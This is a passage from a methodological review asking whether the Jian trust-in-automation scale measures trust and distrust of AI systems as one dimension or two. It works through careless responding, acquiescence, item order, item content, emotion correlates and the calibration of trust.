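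Differences in wording, order or content could each make the first five answers resemble one another more than they resemble the other seven. Researchers who find two factors usually name them trust and distrust, but the items would split in the same place if one of these differences had caused it.

Schmitt and Stults describe an older case of this problem, in two questionnaires about stress at work. All eight items on role conflict described something stressful, and all six items on role ambiguity described something comfortable. Nobody could tell from the answers whether people were distinguishing role conflict from role ambiguity or stressful statements from comfortable ones.

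### Careless answers

Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, tested whether a few careless respondents could create a factor by themselves. They used "careless" for people who read a few items, decide what the questionnaire is about and answer the rest the same way, not for people who answer at random. For example, a student who thinks a lecturer is above average might tick 4 out of 5 for every item, including those that criticize the lecturer.

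They simulated 400 people's answers to 30 items, using correlations from three real data sets. They made 4, 8 or 12 of the items negative and varied the share of careless people from 0 to 20%. With no careless people, the negative items were scattered across several factors. The negative items had begun to cluster at 5% and formed a clear factor at 10%. At 15% and above, every negative item loaded on that factor. The results were much the same for all three data sets, although the negative items had nothing in common except their direction.

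A small example shows why so few people are enough. Suppose trust is one dimension, and among attentive people two items of the same kind correlate at 0.64, while a trust item and a distrust item correlate at −0.64. Suppose also that one person in ten gives the same answer to every item, some ticking 2 throughout and others 6. If these people and the attentive people have the same averages and the same spread of answers, the correlation for everyone is a weighted average of the correlations in the two groups.

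| | Attentive people (90%) | Careless people (10%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two items of the same kind** | 0.64 | 1 | 0.68 |
| **A trust item and a distrust item** | −0.64 | 1 | −0.48 |

The factor correlation is −0.48 divided by 0.68, or about −0.70, when it should be −1. The correlations are nearly the same as in the earlier chatbot example, where a one-factor model failed with only 200 people. *Careless Responding to Reverse-Worded Items* (2006) examines the same problem in confirmatory factor analysis.

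How much careless answers weaken the factor correlation also depends on what people think of the system. Suppose attentive people like it and average 5 on trust items and 3 on distrust items, as in Schmitt and Stults's simulation. If careless people average 5 on everything, the correlation weakens further, to about −0.60. According to SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of work psychologists, inattentive people should instead average close to the midpoint, which would give about −0.73. Someone who answers 4 to every item doesn't weaken the correlation, because reverse scoring leaves a 4 unchanged.

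In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the correlation between trust and distrust was about −0.77 after correcting for random error. If the true correlation were −1, it would take only about 7% of respondents carelessly giving the same answer to every item to produce that figure. The same 7% would also explain the weaker correlation, about −0.56, among people who watched the same video.

That would be roughly 100 of the 1,485 people in the analysis, all of whom had passed the attention checks. Someone who ticked 6 for every item without reading would probably have failed at least one check. Some careless people may have passed because they paid more attention on some pages than on others, but 100 seems too many.

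Wright and colleagues provide stronger evidence against this explanation, because they still found two factors after deleting questionnaires with uniform or apparently contradictory answers. Schmitt and Stults had recommended deleting such questionnaires. This is sensible if researchers already know that the items are opposites, but it also removes anyone who really does both trust and distrust the automation.

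Schmitt and Stults used a simulation to show what could happen if people answered this way, and they called for research on whether people do.

### Misunderstandings, neutral views and a habit of agreeing

Attentive people can also misread reversed items. Scharowski and Perrig write that this happens especially when people don't understand an antonym the way the researchers intended. Such misunderstandings are most common in cross-cultural research.

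None of the statements in the Jian scale contains the word "not", a common cause of misreading. Some contain less common words, such as "underhanded" and "wary", but guessing at the meaning of one word adds random error to one item, which lowers its loading without creating a factor. Such errors would create a factor only if people misunderstood several of the distrust items in the same direction.

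People with neutral views are a more likely source of a second factor. Scharowski and Perrig cite research by Kam and colleagues, who found that such people tend to answer near the midpoint and to agree with both regular and reversed items. A neutral person who answers 4 to every item fits a single dimension, but one who answers 5 or 2 to every item does not. The Jian scale probably encourages low answers, since 1 means "not at all". Someone who doesn't know whether a system is deceptive or dependable could reasonably choose 1 or 2 for both.

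Those low answers would be accurate, but they would still help to produce two factors, as in the earlier example of 30 invented people.

A mild habit of agreeing with any statement is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. It pushes all 12 answers in the same direction and so weakens the negative correlation between trust and distrust items.

The habit of agreeing would need to account for only about 7% of the variation in each answer to turn a true correlation of −1 into the −0.77 in Scharowski and colleagues' data. Judging from their published averages, answers to a single item had a standard deviation of about 2 points on the seven-point scale. People's readiness to agree would therefore need a standard deviation of only about half a point (√0.07 × 2 ≈ 0.5).

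No attention check would detect this habit, because a person can read every word and still answer half a point closer to agreement. Wright and colleagues' deletions would not remove it either, because an operator who ought to answer 6 to trust items and 2 to distrust items, but answers 6 and 3, looks consistent. The evidence against careless answering therefore does not rule out this explanation, and nobody has measured how strong the habit is among people who fill in the Jian scale.

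### The order of the items

The distrust items come first in the original questionnaire, so respondents consider whether the system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful before they are asked whether it is reliable. Gutzwiller and colleagues (2019) found that the questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings. They also counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so the bias could have affected a good deal of research.

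This result matters more for average scores than for the number of factors. Raising everyone's trust ratings by half a point would not change the correlations, so it would not change the factors either. The bias is towards higher trust, which is surprising if one expects negative items at the start to make people suspicious. Perhaps people who have just rejected the idea that a machine is underhanded feel more generous towards it, but that is a guess.

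Item order can create two factors only if it affects how answers correlate. For example, people remember the answer they have just given and may try to be consistent with it, so neighbouring items would correlate more strongly than items far apart.

A rough test using Wright and colleagues' published correlations suggests that the distance between items does not alone explain the split. After reverse scoring, item 5 ("harmful outcome") correlated at 0.61 with item 4, the distrust item before it, but at only 0.39 with item 6, the trust item after it. It correlated more strongly with items 9 and 11 (0.52 and 0.54) than with item 6, although they are much further away. Even items 1 and 12, at opposite ends of the questionnaire, correlated at 0.40.

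Position could also produce a second factor if people settle into one way of answering the five unfavourable statements and then change when the statements turn favourable at item 6. Correlations from a questionnaire in a fixed order cannot rule this out. Wilson, Srite and Loiacono (2017) point out in *A Call for Item-ordering Transparency in Online IS Survey Administration* that online surveys can shuffle the items separately for each person, which removes several biases of a fixed order. If the two factors still appeared after shuffling, position could not be the cause. Shuffling would not separate trust from favourable phrasing, though, because each statement would keep its wording.

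### Confidence in performance and fear of deceit

The two factors might also reflect a difference in subject between the trust and distrust items. Most of the trust items are about whether the system works, while most of the distrust items are about whether it deceives or does harm. A cheap satnav might be unreliable without being underhanded, and a shopping assistant might work well while steering its users towards the products that pay its owner most. People could distinguish these systems on two one-dimensional scales, one from incompetent to competent and the other from dishonest to honest.

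Psychologists have had a similar argument about mood. PANAS, the mood questionnaire that Scharowski and colleagues gave their participants, has ten words for positive feelings and ten for negative ones. The two scores usually correlate only weakly, and many researchers concluded that good and bad moods are independent. Russell and Carroll replied in 1999 that the correlation depends partly on which words researchers choose. "Enthusiastic" is pleasant and energetic, so its opposite is something like "gloomy" or "sluggish". "Afraid" is unpleasant but also energetic, so it is the opposite of "enthusiastic" only in pleasantness. Words like these could correlate weakly even if good and bad moods are opposites.

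The same criticism applies to the Jian scale. "Deceptive" is the opposite of "honest", not of "reliable", so a difference between people's answers to the "reliable" and "deceptive" items may show only that they can tell competence from honesty.

However, two of the trust items allow a test of this explanation because they are close in content to the distrust items. "The system has integrity" is roughly the opposite of being deceptive or underhanded, and "the system provides security" is roughly the opposite of causing harm. If people were separating honesty and safety from performance, these two items should correlate strongly with the matching distrust items. The table shows the correlations from Wright and colleagues' full set of questionnaires, after reverse scoring.

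| Distrust item | With the trust item closest in content | With "dependable" | With "reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive** | 0.37 (integrity) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **Underhanded** | 0.35 (integrity) | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| **Harmful outcome** | 0.39 (security) | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The matching items were related less closely than the items about performance. "Integrity" correlated at 0.80 with "reliable", more than twice as strongly as with "deceptive". In the smaller set, with one questionnaire per person, the differences in the table mostly disappear, but the matching items are still not clearly closer. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a split between honesty and performance. But people may not know what integrity means in a machine, and if they take it to mean that the software is soundly built, the item becomes another one about performance.

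Scharowski and colleagues found similar evidence with a chatbot. The bad version made elementary mistakes, and nothing suggested that it had anything to gain from them, yet its average distrust score was more than twice that of the good version. People evidently use the distrust items to report incompetence as well as dishonesty.

A direct test would compare a system that performs badly with one that treats its users unfairly. If the factors reflect content, poor performance should mainly lower the trust scores, and unfair treatment should mainly raise the distrust scores. McGrath and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment. For an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan, poor performance lowered the total score on all 12 items by 1.9 standard deviations, and unfair treatment lowered it by 2.5. These totals do not show which items changed most.

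Item content could also matter because the statements differ in strength. Calling a machine underhanded takes a more negative opinion than saying one is not confident in it. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, reverse-scored distrust averaged 1.0 to 1.2 points higher than trust for all four videos, so people rejected the distrust items more strongly than they endorsed the trust items. If the distrust items register only strongly negative opinions and the trust items only positive ones, they behave like Rönkkö and Cho's two thermometers, which measure the same temperature but cover different parts of the range.

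Other questionnaires can produce a factor of unfavourable opinions that is not labelled distrust. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a new questionnaire with four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. People can consider a system risky because the stakes are high, even if they expect it to behave well. A separate risk factor therefore does not necessarily measure distrust, and the Jian scale's item about harmful outcomes may also partly measure risk.

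### What researchers decided about other questionnaires

Questionnaires that mix favourable and unfavourable items have often produced two factors, but researchers have not always treated these as separate dimensions. The closest comparison is the System Usability Scale, a widely used questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. Researchers at first assumed that it measured one thing, but factor analysis separated the positive items from the negative ones. Scharowski and Perrig report that Lewis and Sauro recommended still treating it as one dimension, because no theory of usability justifies separating the two.

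The Rosenberg self-esteem scale has had a similar history. Half of its ten items are favourable, such as being satisfied with oneself, and half are unfavourable, such as feeling useless at times. The two halves often form separate factors. Some psychologists have argued that self-criticism is more than a lack of self-esteem, but many attribute the second factor to wording and still use a single score.

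Rewriting items in the opposite direction has given mixed results. Schmitt and Stults report that when psychologists did this with the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire meant to measure authoritarian attitudes, the original and reversed versions correlated at only 0.20. This suggested that many people had been agreeing with items whatever they said. When other researchers reversed the items of the MMPI, a long personality test, the two versions correlated highly. The effect of wording differs from one questionnaire to another, so neither result necessarily holds for the Jian scale.

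Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their two factors, but argue that trust differs from usability because a theory supports separating trust from distrust. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies had argued that distrust was separate before the Jian scale existed, so nobody had to invent a second construct to explain an awkward result. Scharowski and colleagues add that theory, rather than statistics, should determine the structure of a psychological construct.

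The theory is a good reason to take the second factor seriously, and it makes trust a better candidate for two dimensions than usability is. But it does not make the factor analysis stronger evidence, because both the theory and a wording effect predict a split between items 5 and 6. Finding the split there does not favour either explanation.

Anyone who uses theory to decide the matter also has to accept that the theory could be wrong, since whether trust and distrust vary separately in real people is a factual question. If a split between them is evidence for the theory, then failing to find one with better items has to be evidence against it.

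### A study that could separate the explanations

To find out what causes the second factor, researchers would have to vary attitude, phrasing, position and content separately. They could begin by writing both the trust items and the distrust items in two forms.

| | Affirmed | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | I am confident that the system tells me the truth | I am not confident that the system tells me the truth |
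| **Distrust** | I suspect that the system misleads me | I do not suspect that the system misleads me |

All four statements are about honesty, so differences in content can't split them into two factors. A matching set could cover whether the system does its job well or badly. Further sets could start from the work of Pessianzadeh and colleagues, who derived six aspects of trust and seven of distrust from 37 candidates in earlier research. Most of these aspects form pairs, such as competence and incompetence, transparency and opaqueness, or benevolence and malevolence.

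Researchers would need to choose such pairs carefully. "Incompetent" means little more than "not competent", so a distrust item built on it would be a trust item in reverse, the problem Schoorman, Mayer and Davis complained about. The statements in the table avoid this. A newcomer to the system can agree with both negated statements, since they are neither confident that it is truthful nor suspicious that it is misleading them. The lawyer who expects a chatbot's summary to be mostly right but to contain an invented citation might agree with both affirmed statements.

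Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the answers.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| **Separate attitudes** | The two statements about confidence form one factor and the two about suspicion form another |
| **Favourable or unfavourable phrasing** | "Confident" goes with "do not suspect", and "not confident" goes with "suspect" |
| **A habit of agreeing** | Trust and distrust correlate close to −1 once the habit is removed |
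| **Position** | The two factors disappear when each person sees the statements in a random order |
| **Content** | Statements about honesty separate from statements about performance, whichever attitude they express |

Using both affirmed and negated statements also cancels out the habit of agreeing. Suppose someone's trust is 5 on a seven-point scale, but they add a point to every answer. They give 6 to the affirmed statement and 4 to the negated one, instead of 5 and 3. Reverse scoring leaves the 4 unchanged, and the average of 6 and 4 is 5, which is correct. On the Jian scale the habit does not cancel out, because every trust item is favourable and every distrust item is unfavourable.

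The researchers could then fit trust and distrust factors together with factors for wording. In the Jian scale, a factor for unfavourable wording covers the same five items as distrust, so the two cannot be told apart. The new questionnaire would separate them, because the wording factor would cover half of the trust items and half of the distrust items. If the correlation between trust and distrust were then close to −1, the second factor in earlier studies probably came from how the items were worded. If it stayed around −0.7, wording alone would not explain the second factor.

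The design has drawbacks. Three statements for each combination of two subjects and four forms would make 24 items, twice as many as in the Jian scale. Schmitt and Stults warn that people get bored with long series of similar statements, and bored respondents may overlook the "not" in the negated forms, so attention checks would matter more than they do now. The new questionnaire would also need its own validation. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers how researchers have altered the Jian scale, warns that changing a validated questionnaire can easily undo the validation.

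No published study of trust in automation or AI seems to have used the full design. A much cheaper experiment could use part of it. Researchers could give half the participants the 12 original items in the usual order and the other half the same items shuffled. They could also ask everyone a few pairs of opposite questions on unrelated subjects, such as whether they like crowded places and whether they dislike them, to measure how readily each person agrees. Adding that measure to the factor model would show how much of the gap between −0.77 and −1 comes from the habit of agreeing.

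## Whether trust and distrust have different causes, correlates and effects

If the second factor reflects a separate attitude, it should have causes or effects of its own, whereas a factor produced only by the wording of the items should have little relation to anything outside the questionnaire. Researchers can look for such causes and effects by comparing people's trust and distrust scores with, for example, their emotions, how the system behaved and what they did afterwards.

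Yamani and colleagues point out that if trust and distrust are one dimension, anything that raises trust should lower distrust. Likewise, anything that correlates with trust should correlate about as strongly with distrust, in the opposite direction. If a system's politeness correlates at 0.30 with trust, it should correlate at about −0.29 with distrust, slightly weaker because the distrust score contains a little more random error. A clear departure from this pattern is evidence against a single dimension. Separate things can also move in opposite directions because they share a cause, as when a cold spell raises heating bills and lowers ice-cream sales, so a perfect match is weaker evidence against two dimensions.

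Trust and distrust can be separate attitudes and still be correlated. *The Same or Different?* (Capiola, Alarcon and colleagues, 2022) describes the debate as a choice between a continuum and "orthogonal" constructs, which strictly means uncorrelated ones. The correlations of −0.47 to −0.77 from the Jian scale fit neither option well, so a more useful question is whether distrust ever has an effect that low trust does not.

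### Emotions and other questionnaires

Scharowski and colleagues also asked people how they felt during each video and how much they trusted the system in the situation shown. They expected positive emotions to go mainly with trust and negative emotions mainly with distrust, because Luhmann had described distrust as more emotional than trust. The first two columns below give the correlations they published. The last two give rough correlations calculated from their averages. These calculations remove the difference between good and bad systems in the same way as for the −0.47.

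| | Trust, everyone | Distrust, everyone | Trust, same kind of system | Distrust, same kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the situation** | 0.85 | −0.78 | 0.71 | −0.58 |
| **Positive emotion** | 0.41 | −0.17 | 0.41 | −0.08 |
| **Negative emotion** | −0.32 | 0.46 | −0.11 | 0.32 |

For everyone together, the correlations with trust and distrust are close to mirror images in the first row, but not in the rows for emotion. If distrust were simply trust reversed, with some random error, the correlation of 0.41 between positive emotion and trust would imply about −0.40 for distrust, and the −0.32 for negative emotion would imply about 0.31. The actual correlation with distrust is much weaker than predicted for positive emotion and stronger than predicted for negative emotion, and random error cannot explain both differences. Among people who watched the same kind of system, positive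 emotion is almost unrelated to distrust, and negative emotion is only weakly related to trust. This is some of the best evidence for two dimensions from the Jian scale.

A habit of choosing high numbers could also produce this pattern. The emotion questionnaire runs from "very slightly or not at all" to "extremely", almost the same labels as the Jian scale, and people who tend to choose high numbers will do so on both. This adds a positive amount to every correlation in the table. Suppose the true correlation of positive emotion is 0.29 with trust and −0.29 with distrust. If the habit adds 0.12 to each, the results are the published values, 0.41 and −0.17. Likewise, if the true correlation of negative emotion is −0.39 with trust and 0.39 with distrust, adding 0.07 to each gives −0.32 and 0.46.

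The habit would not have to be especially strong. If it accounted for about 11% of the variation in trust scores, it could turn a true correlation of −1 between trust and distrust into −0.77. To explain the emotion results as well, it would need to account for about 13% of the variation in positive emotion scores and 5% in negative ones.

The limits of the rating scales may also matter. After the bad videos, average trust was about 2 on a scale that starts at 1, while average distrust was nearly 5. Someone who found the video especially upsetting could still rate distrust higher, but had little room to rate trust lower. Negative emotion would then correlate more strongly with distrust than with trust, even if both scores measured one attitude.

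Yamani and colleagues found another asymmetry when they compared the Jian scale with Chancey's questionnaire. The Jian scale's trust factor predicted people's answers about what the alarm did, how it worked and why its designers built it, with small to medium effects. Its distrust factor predicted none of these answers. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, it should have predicted all three in the opposite direction.

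This result has the same weakness as the emotion results, because every item on the other questionnaire is favourable. If the true correlations were 0.15 with trust and -0.15 with distrust, and a habit of giving high ratings added 0.15 to each, the observed correlations would be 0.30 and 0. Oddly, distrust was unrelated to views about why the designers built the system, although anyone who suspected the alarm of being deceptive should have doubted its purpose. Perhaps few students had such suspicions about an alarm in a simple flight simulator. If so, their distrust scores would be weak evidence about deception.

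### What changes trust and distrust

In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, trust was lower for the bad systems than for the good ones, and distrust was higher by almost the same amount. People also rated the good car as riskier than the good chatbot, with averages of 39 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Trust was 0.47 points lower for the good car than for the good chatbot, and distrust was higher by a similar amount, 0.59 points. The bad car was also rated much riskier than the bad chatbot, at 89 and 46, but its trust and distrust scores were close to the chatbot's.

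The one-dimension view predicts these results, but the videos were not designed to change trust and distrust separately. A car that seems about to hit a pedestrian gives people a reason to expect harm and also removes a reason to expect help. A better test would change only one of these reasons.

Wright and colleagues made subtler changes to a system. Their 20 participants worked with the threat-detecting agent under four conditions, two of which appeared earlier in the comparison of scoring methods.

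| What the agent did | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **Gave no reasons** | 4.67 | 2.42 |
| **Explained its reasoning** | 4.97 | 2.23 |
| **Explained and showed what it had inferred from the participant** | 5.16 | 2.14 |
| **Explained, but left the participant to fill in missing reasons** | 4.50 | 2.55 |

Across the four conditions, the higher the average trust, the lower the average distrust, with a correlation of −0.996. Distrust changed by only about 0.6 points for each point of trust, but this smaller change does not indicate a second dimension.

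Wright and colleagues nevertheless present the experiment as support for separate scores, partly because they found a significant interaction, meaning that the conditions affected trust differently from distrust. But they had not reversed the distrust scores. When trust falls and distrust rises, an analysis of unreversed scores will tend to find an interaction, so the one-dimension view also predicts this result.

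Their other reason comes from correlations. During each task, participants also rated how reliable the agent was. These ratings correlated significantly with trust in all four conditions, but with distrust in only one. Wright and colleagues conclude that distrust is more distinct from perceived reliability than trust is. Trust and distrust had a significant negative correlation with each other in three conditions but not in the fourth.

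With 20 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose perceived reliability correlated at 0.50 with trust and −0.40 with distrust. Only the first would be significant, but the 95% confidence intervals, ignoring the sign, would run from 0.07 to 0.77 and from −0.05 to 0.72. These intervals overlap too much to show which correlation is stronger. To show a difference, the researchers would have to test the two correlations against each other. The correlations with distrust were also in the expected direction in all four conditions. The trust score includes the item "the system is reliable", so it should correlate more strongly with perceived reliability whichever view is right.

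Research on websites has found a clearer difference in causes. In *Trust and distrust on the web*, Seckler, Heinz and colleagues (2015) asked 118 Americans to describe a time they had felt exceptionally distrustful of a website, and another 103 to describe a time they had felt exceptionally trustful of one. The researchers sorted each story by the website feature that seemed most important in it.

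| Main feature in the story | Distrust stories | Trust stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Visual design** | 20% | 7% |
| **Structure, such as pop-ups and ease of use** | 24% | 10% |
| **Content, such as privacy, security signs and promises** | 52% | 47% |
| **Customer service and links to the real world** | 3% | 11% |
| **Reviews, friends' recommendations and past experience** | 1% | 26% |

The causes differed within the content category too. Signs of security, such as an encrypted connection, were the main feature in 22 trust stories and four distrust stories. Implausible promises were the main feature in 15 distrust stories and no trust stories.

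People reported the causes they remembered and may have missed others. Fifteen people blamed pop-ups or adverts for their distrust, but nobody said they trusted a website because it had none. The absence of pop-ups is easy to overlook, even if it increases trust. Nearly half of the distrust stories were also about a first visit, when people had no past experience of the website to mention.

Trust and distrust could have different causes and still be a single attitude, just as wages raise and rent lowers the same bank balance. Seckler and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Heinz's (2015) doctoral thesis, *User Research in Human-Computer Interaction*, which includes their article, goes further and takes the same results as support for two coexisting constructs, which is a less safe conclusion than the article's.

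If one feature reliably raised trust without lowering distrust, and another lowered distrust without raising trust, the pattern would be harder to explain with one dimension. Earlier researchers claimed to have found such features, but their results conflict. According to Seckler and colleagues, Chang and Fang found that a positive brand image reduced distrust but had no effect on trust, while Andrade and colleagues found that a bank's brand raised trust but had no effect on distrust. Signs of privacy and security affected both attitudes in two studies and neither in a third. Some of these differences may come from the websites, since a brand probably matters more for a bank than for a small shop, but the conflicting results make it hard to name a feature that consistently affects only one attitude.

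Seckler and colleagues also asked people to rate the website's honesty, benevolence and competence from 1 to 7. In the trust stories, all three averaged between 6.3 and 6.5. In the distrust stories, honesty and benevolence averaged 2.5 and 2.6, but competence averaged 3.6. People could therefore distrust a website they thought moderately competent, which fits Sitkin and Roth's idea that distrust comes from a clash of values. Cho's results, however, suggested the opposite.

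Reddit posts about generative AI do not fit Sitkin and Roth's idea well either. Pessianzadeh and colleagues asked crowdworkers what the trust or distrust in each post was about. The most common subjects of trust were competence (747 posts) and reliability (611), and the most common subjects of distrust were unreliability (689) and incompetence (563). Dishonesty and deception each came up in fewer than 160 posts, and malevolence in 60. People on Reddit mostly trust or distrust AI based on how well it works, and their most frequent reason for both is their own experience of using it. These causes of trust and distrust look much more like opposites than the ones in the website stories.

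### Effects on behaviour and in the brain

Trust and distrust could also be separate in that they lead to different behaviour. Benamati, Serva and Fuller (2006), in *Are Trust and Distrust Distinct Constructs?*, surveyed over 500 students at two universities about online banking. They examined how the students' views of trustworthiness were related to trust and distrust, and how trust and distrust were related to intentions to use online banking.

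Researchers can use such a survey to test whether distrust helps to predict intentions once they know a person's trust. A positive result does not prove that distrust is separate, because two imperfect measures of a single attitude can produce the same result. Suppose there is only one attitude, and it correlates at 0.5 with people's intention to use a service. The trust score correlates at 0.8 with this attitude, and the distrust score at −0.9. If a researcher uses both scores to predict the intention, trust has a weight of 0.16 and distrust a weight of −0.34. Distrust appears to have its own effect, larger than that of trust, only because each score makes up for some of the random error in the other.

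In one study, 324 people in Hong Kong visited two online shops and then answered questions about them. Trust had a weight of 0.18 in predicting their intention to buy, and distrust had a weight of −0.39. Random error may not fully explain this difference, because the items were closely related to their factors. Still, an analysis has to remove random error before the larger weight for distrust can count as evidence that distrust is a separate attitude.

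An intention to buy is also not the same as reliance. Pessianzadeh and colleagues cite research in which trust increased people's intentions to act and distrust reduced them, but one dimension could also explain these opposite effects. Scharowski and colleagues leave open whether high distrust predicts reliance on AI better than low trust does, and suggest that researchers test it. Measuring two kinds of behaviour would be even more informative. Among lawyers who use a chatbot, for example, trust might predict who asks it for a summary, while distrust might predict who looks up every citation in the summary. One overall score could not easily explain that pattern, because a lawyer who does both would need a high score for the first behaviour and a low score for the second.

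Dimoka (2010), in *What Does the Brain Tell Us About Trust and Distrust?*, scanned people's brains while they dealt with four online sellers whose profiles combined high or low trust with high or low distrust. Trust and distrust activated different brain areas, and Dimoka concluded that they are distinct constructs with different neurological processes. According to Scharowski and colleagues, the areas for trust are involved in reward, prediction and uncertainty, and the areas for distrust are involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

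Trust and distrust could activate different brain areas and still be one dimension. Human skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, but temperature is a single scale. Likewise, the brain could register good and bad news about a seller in separate systems and then combine them in a single judgement. Imaging can therefore show that the processes differ without showing that people end up with two attitudes.

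Dimoka's choice of sellers is more useful than the location of the brain activity for testing whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two. One seller's profile gave buyers reasons for both trust and distrust, and another's gave them little reason for either. On a single scale, both sellers would fall somewhere in the middle, so buyers should react to them in much the same way. If buyers consistently reacted differently, such as in how much they would pay, a single score would miss something that affects behaviour. The profiles do not show whether buyers felt both attitudes, because a person given reasons for trust and distrust may weigh them up and arrive at mild trust.

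### Looking for people who have both attitudes

Researchers can extend the comparison between those two sellers to every combination of trust and distrust. Moody, Lowry and Galletta (2015), in *It's complicated*, used polynomial regression and response surface analysis to study trust, distrust and ambivalence in online transactions. Ambivalence means being pulled in two directions. In its usual form, the method predicts an outcome from both scores, their squares and their product:

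outcome = b₀ + b₁T + b₂D + b₃T² + b₄TD + b₅D²

T is the trust score and D the distrust score. If only the balance between them matters, the outcome depends on T − D, so someone who answers 2 for both should have the same outcome as someone who answers 6 for both. In the equation, b₁ + b₂ and b₃ + b₄ + b₅ would then both equal zero. If the outcome is how torn people feel, the two-dimension view predicts that the person who answers 6 feels more torn. A habit of agreeing could also cause this difference, since a person who agrees with everything will agree that they feel torn. An outcome that does not depend on self-reports, such as whether people check the system's work, would avoid this problem.

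A simpler approach is to count the people who score high on both trust and distrust, but the count depends on the cutoff for a high score. Among the 324 shoppers in Hong Kong, 36% had either high trust with high distrust or low trust with low distrust. Because this figure combines the two groups, it doesn't show how many people had both attitudes. It is also less impressive than it sounds. If researchers count every score above the median as high and the scores are normally distributed, about 20% of people fall into these two groups when the correlation between trust and distrust is −0.8, and 36% do when it is −0.42. Random error alone could produce a correlation of −0.8 between two measures of a single attitude. In a group that mostly distrusts a shop, someone just above the median for trust may also not trust it at all.

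In their Reddit research, Pessianzadeh and colleagues counted mixed attitudes directly, although they counted posts rather than people. Of the 2,227 crowdworker-labelled posts that the researchers kept, 979 expressed only distrust, 812 only trust, 369 neither and 67 (3%) both. The researchers then used an AI model, GPT-5.1, to label all of their roughly 230,000 posts, and it labelled 1% as expressing both.

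The 1% is almost certainly too low. In a test against the crowdworkers' labels, the model found only 15% of the posts that expressed both attitudes, and half of the posts it labelled "both" did not belong there. Correcting for these two errors gives about 4% of all posts, but this figure is very rough because the test included only about 13 posts that the crowdworkers had labelled "both". The 3% may also be too low, because the researchers discarded posts without a majority label, and people are especially likely to disagree about a post that expresses mixed feelings, with one labelling it "trust", another "distrust" and a third "both".

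However, a post could get the label "both" without expressing strong feelings. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wrote that ChatGPT generally writes coherent text but sometimes makes mistakes. That user may have had a single, fairly favourable opinion of ChatGPT and been describing its strengths and weaknesses. Other posts may express trust for one task and distrust for another, which a single scale can describe with one rating for each task.

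The count also cannot show whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes, because Pessianzadeh and colleagues built that assumption into their definitions and labels. They write that trust and distrust coexist in discussions of generative AI, with 31% of posts expressing trust and 26% distrust. The two do coexist on Reddit as a whole, but they would also coexist if half of its users trusted AI completely and the other half distrusted it completely.

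## Calibration when a person can trust and distrust a system at once

Research on calibration usually assumes that a person has one attitude towards a system and can make two errors, trusting it too much or too little. If distrust is a separate attitude, researchers also have to decide what would make it accurate.

### One attitude and two errors

Calibration is hard to measure even for trust alone, because trust and trustworthiness have no common unit. Nobody can say whether a trust score of 5 out of 7 is too high for a system that is right 80% of the time. Definitions are also often missing. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) cites a review in which 75% of the articles on appropriate trust in AI did not define the term.

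Some researchers measure behaviour instead. Raees and Papangelis, who found 22 studies of this kind, define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To avoid both, people have to tell good advice from bad. A doctor who accepts every diagnosis from a system that is right 95% of the time will usually be right, but will also accept every wrong diagnosis. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) object that anyone who could always tell the difference would hardly need the system. They think a more realistic aim is for people to notice some errors and have a sense of when to be suspicious.

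A total score on the Jian scale says little about whether people have that sense, as these two invented users show.

| User | Trust | Distrust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced user who has seen the system do well and badly** | 6 | 6 | 4.33 |
| **Newcomer with hardly any basis for a view** | 3 | 2 | 4.25 |

If researchers decided that this system deserved a total of about 4.3, they would count both users as well calibrated, even though the experienced user has reasons for the score and the newcomer came close to it by chance.

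Totals can also miss changes over time. Because the total contains seven trust items and only five distrust items, a one-point rise in trust cancels a 1.4-point rise in distrust. Suppose a new feature explains what a system does well and where it tends to fail, and users' trust rises from 4 to 5 while their distrust rises from 2 to 3.4. The total stays at 4.83, so the researchers report that the explanations had no effect. This could well happen, because explanations can give people reasons for both trust and distrust, as Peters and Scharlau point out.

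### Matching distrust to untrustworthiness

On the simplest view, people should distrust a system to the extent that it is untrustworthy. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) make this idea precise in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that people always trust an AI system to keep a particular "contract", such as to predict correctly, to treat racial groups alike or to keep data private. A person trusts the system on a contract if they believe it can keep the contract and they accept being vulnerable to what it does. They distrust it if they believe it can't keep the contract and therefore don't accept that vulnerability. Someone with no belief either way neither trusts nor distrusts it.

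Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a user trusts a system because it has a polished interface. This trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the predictions got worse. The user may well be right about the system, since companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models. Distrust is warranted only if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. A person who distrusts a translation tool because its website looks amateurish has unwarranted distrust, even if the translations are poor.

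To test for this, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. This test would distinguish the two users in the table above. If the system got worse, the experienced user would probably notice and change their scores, but a newcomer who had no evidence might not.

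Under these definitions, nobody can both trust and distrust a system on the same contract, because they would have to believe both that the system can keep the contract and that it can't. A well-calibrated person's distrust score is therefore redundant. A system that deserves a trust score of 5.5 deserves a distrust score of 2.5, and a person who gives 6 for both has made at least one mistake.

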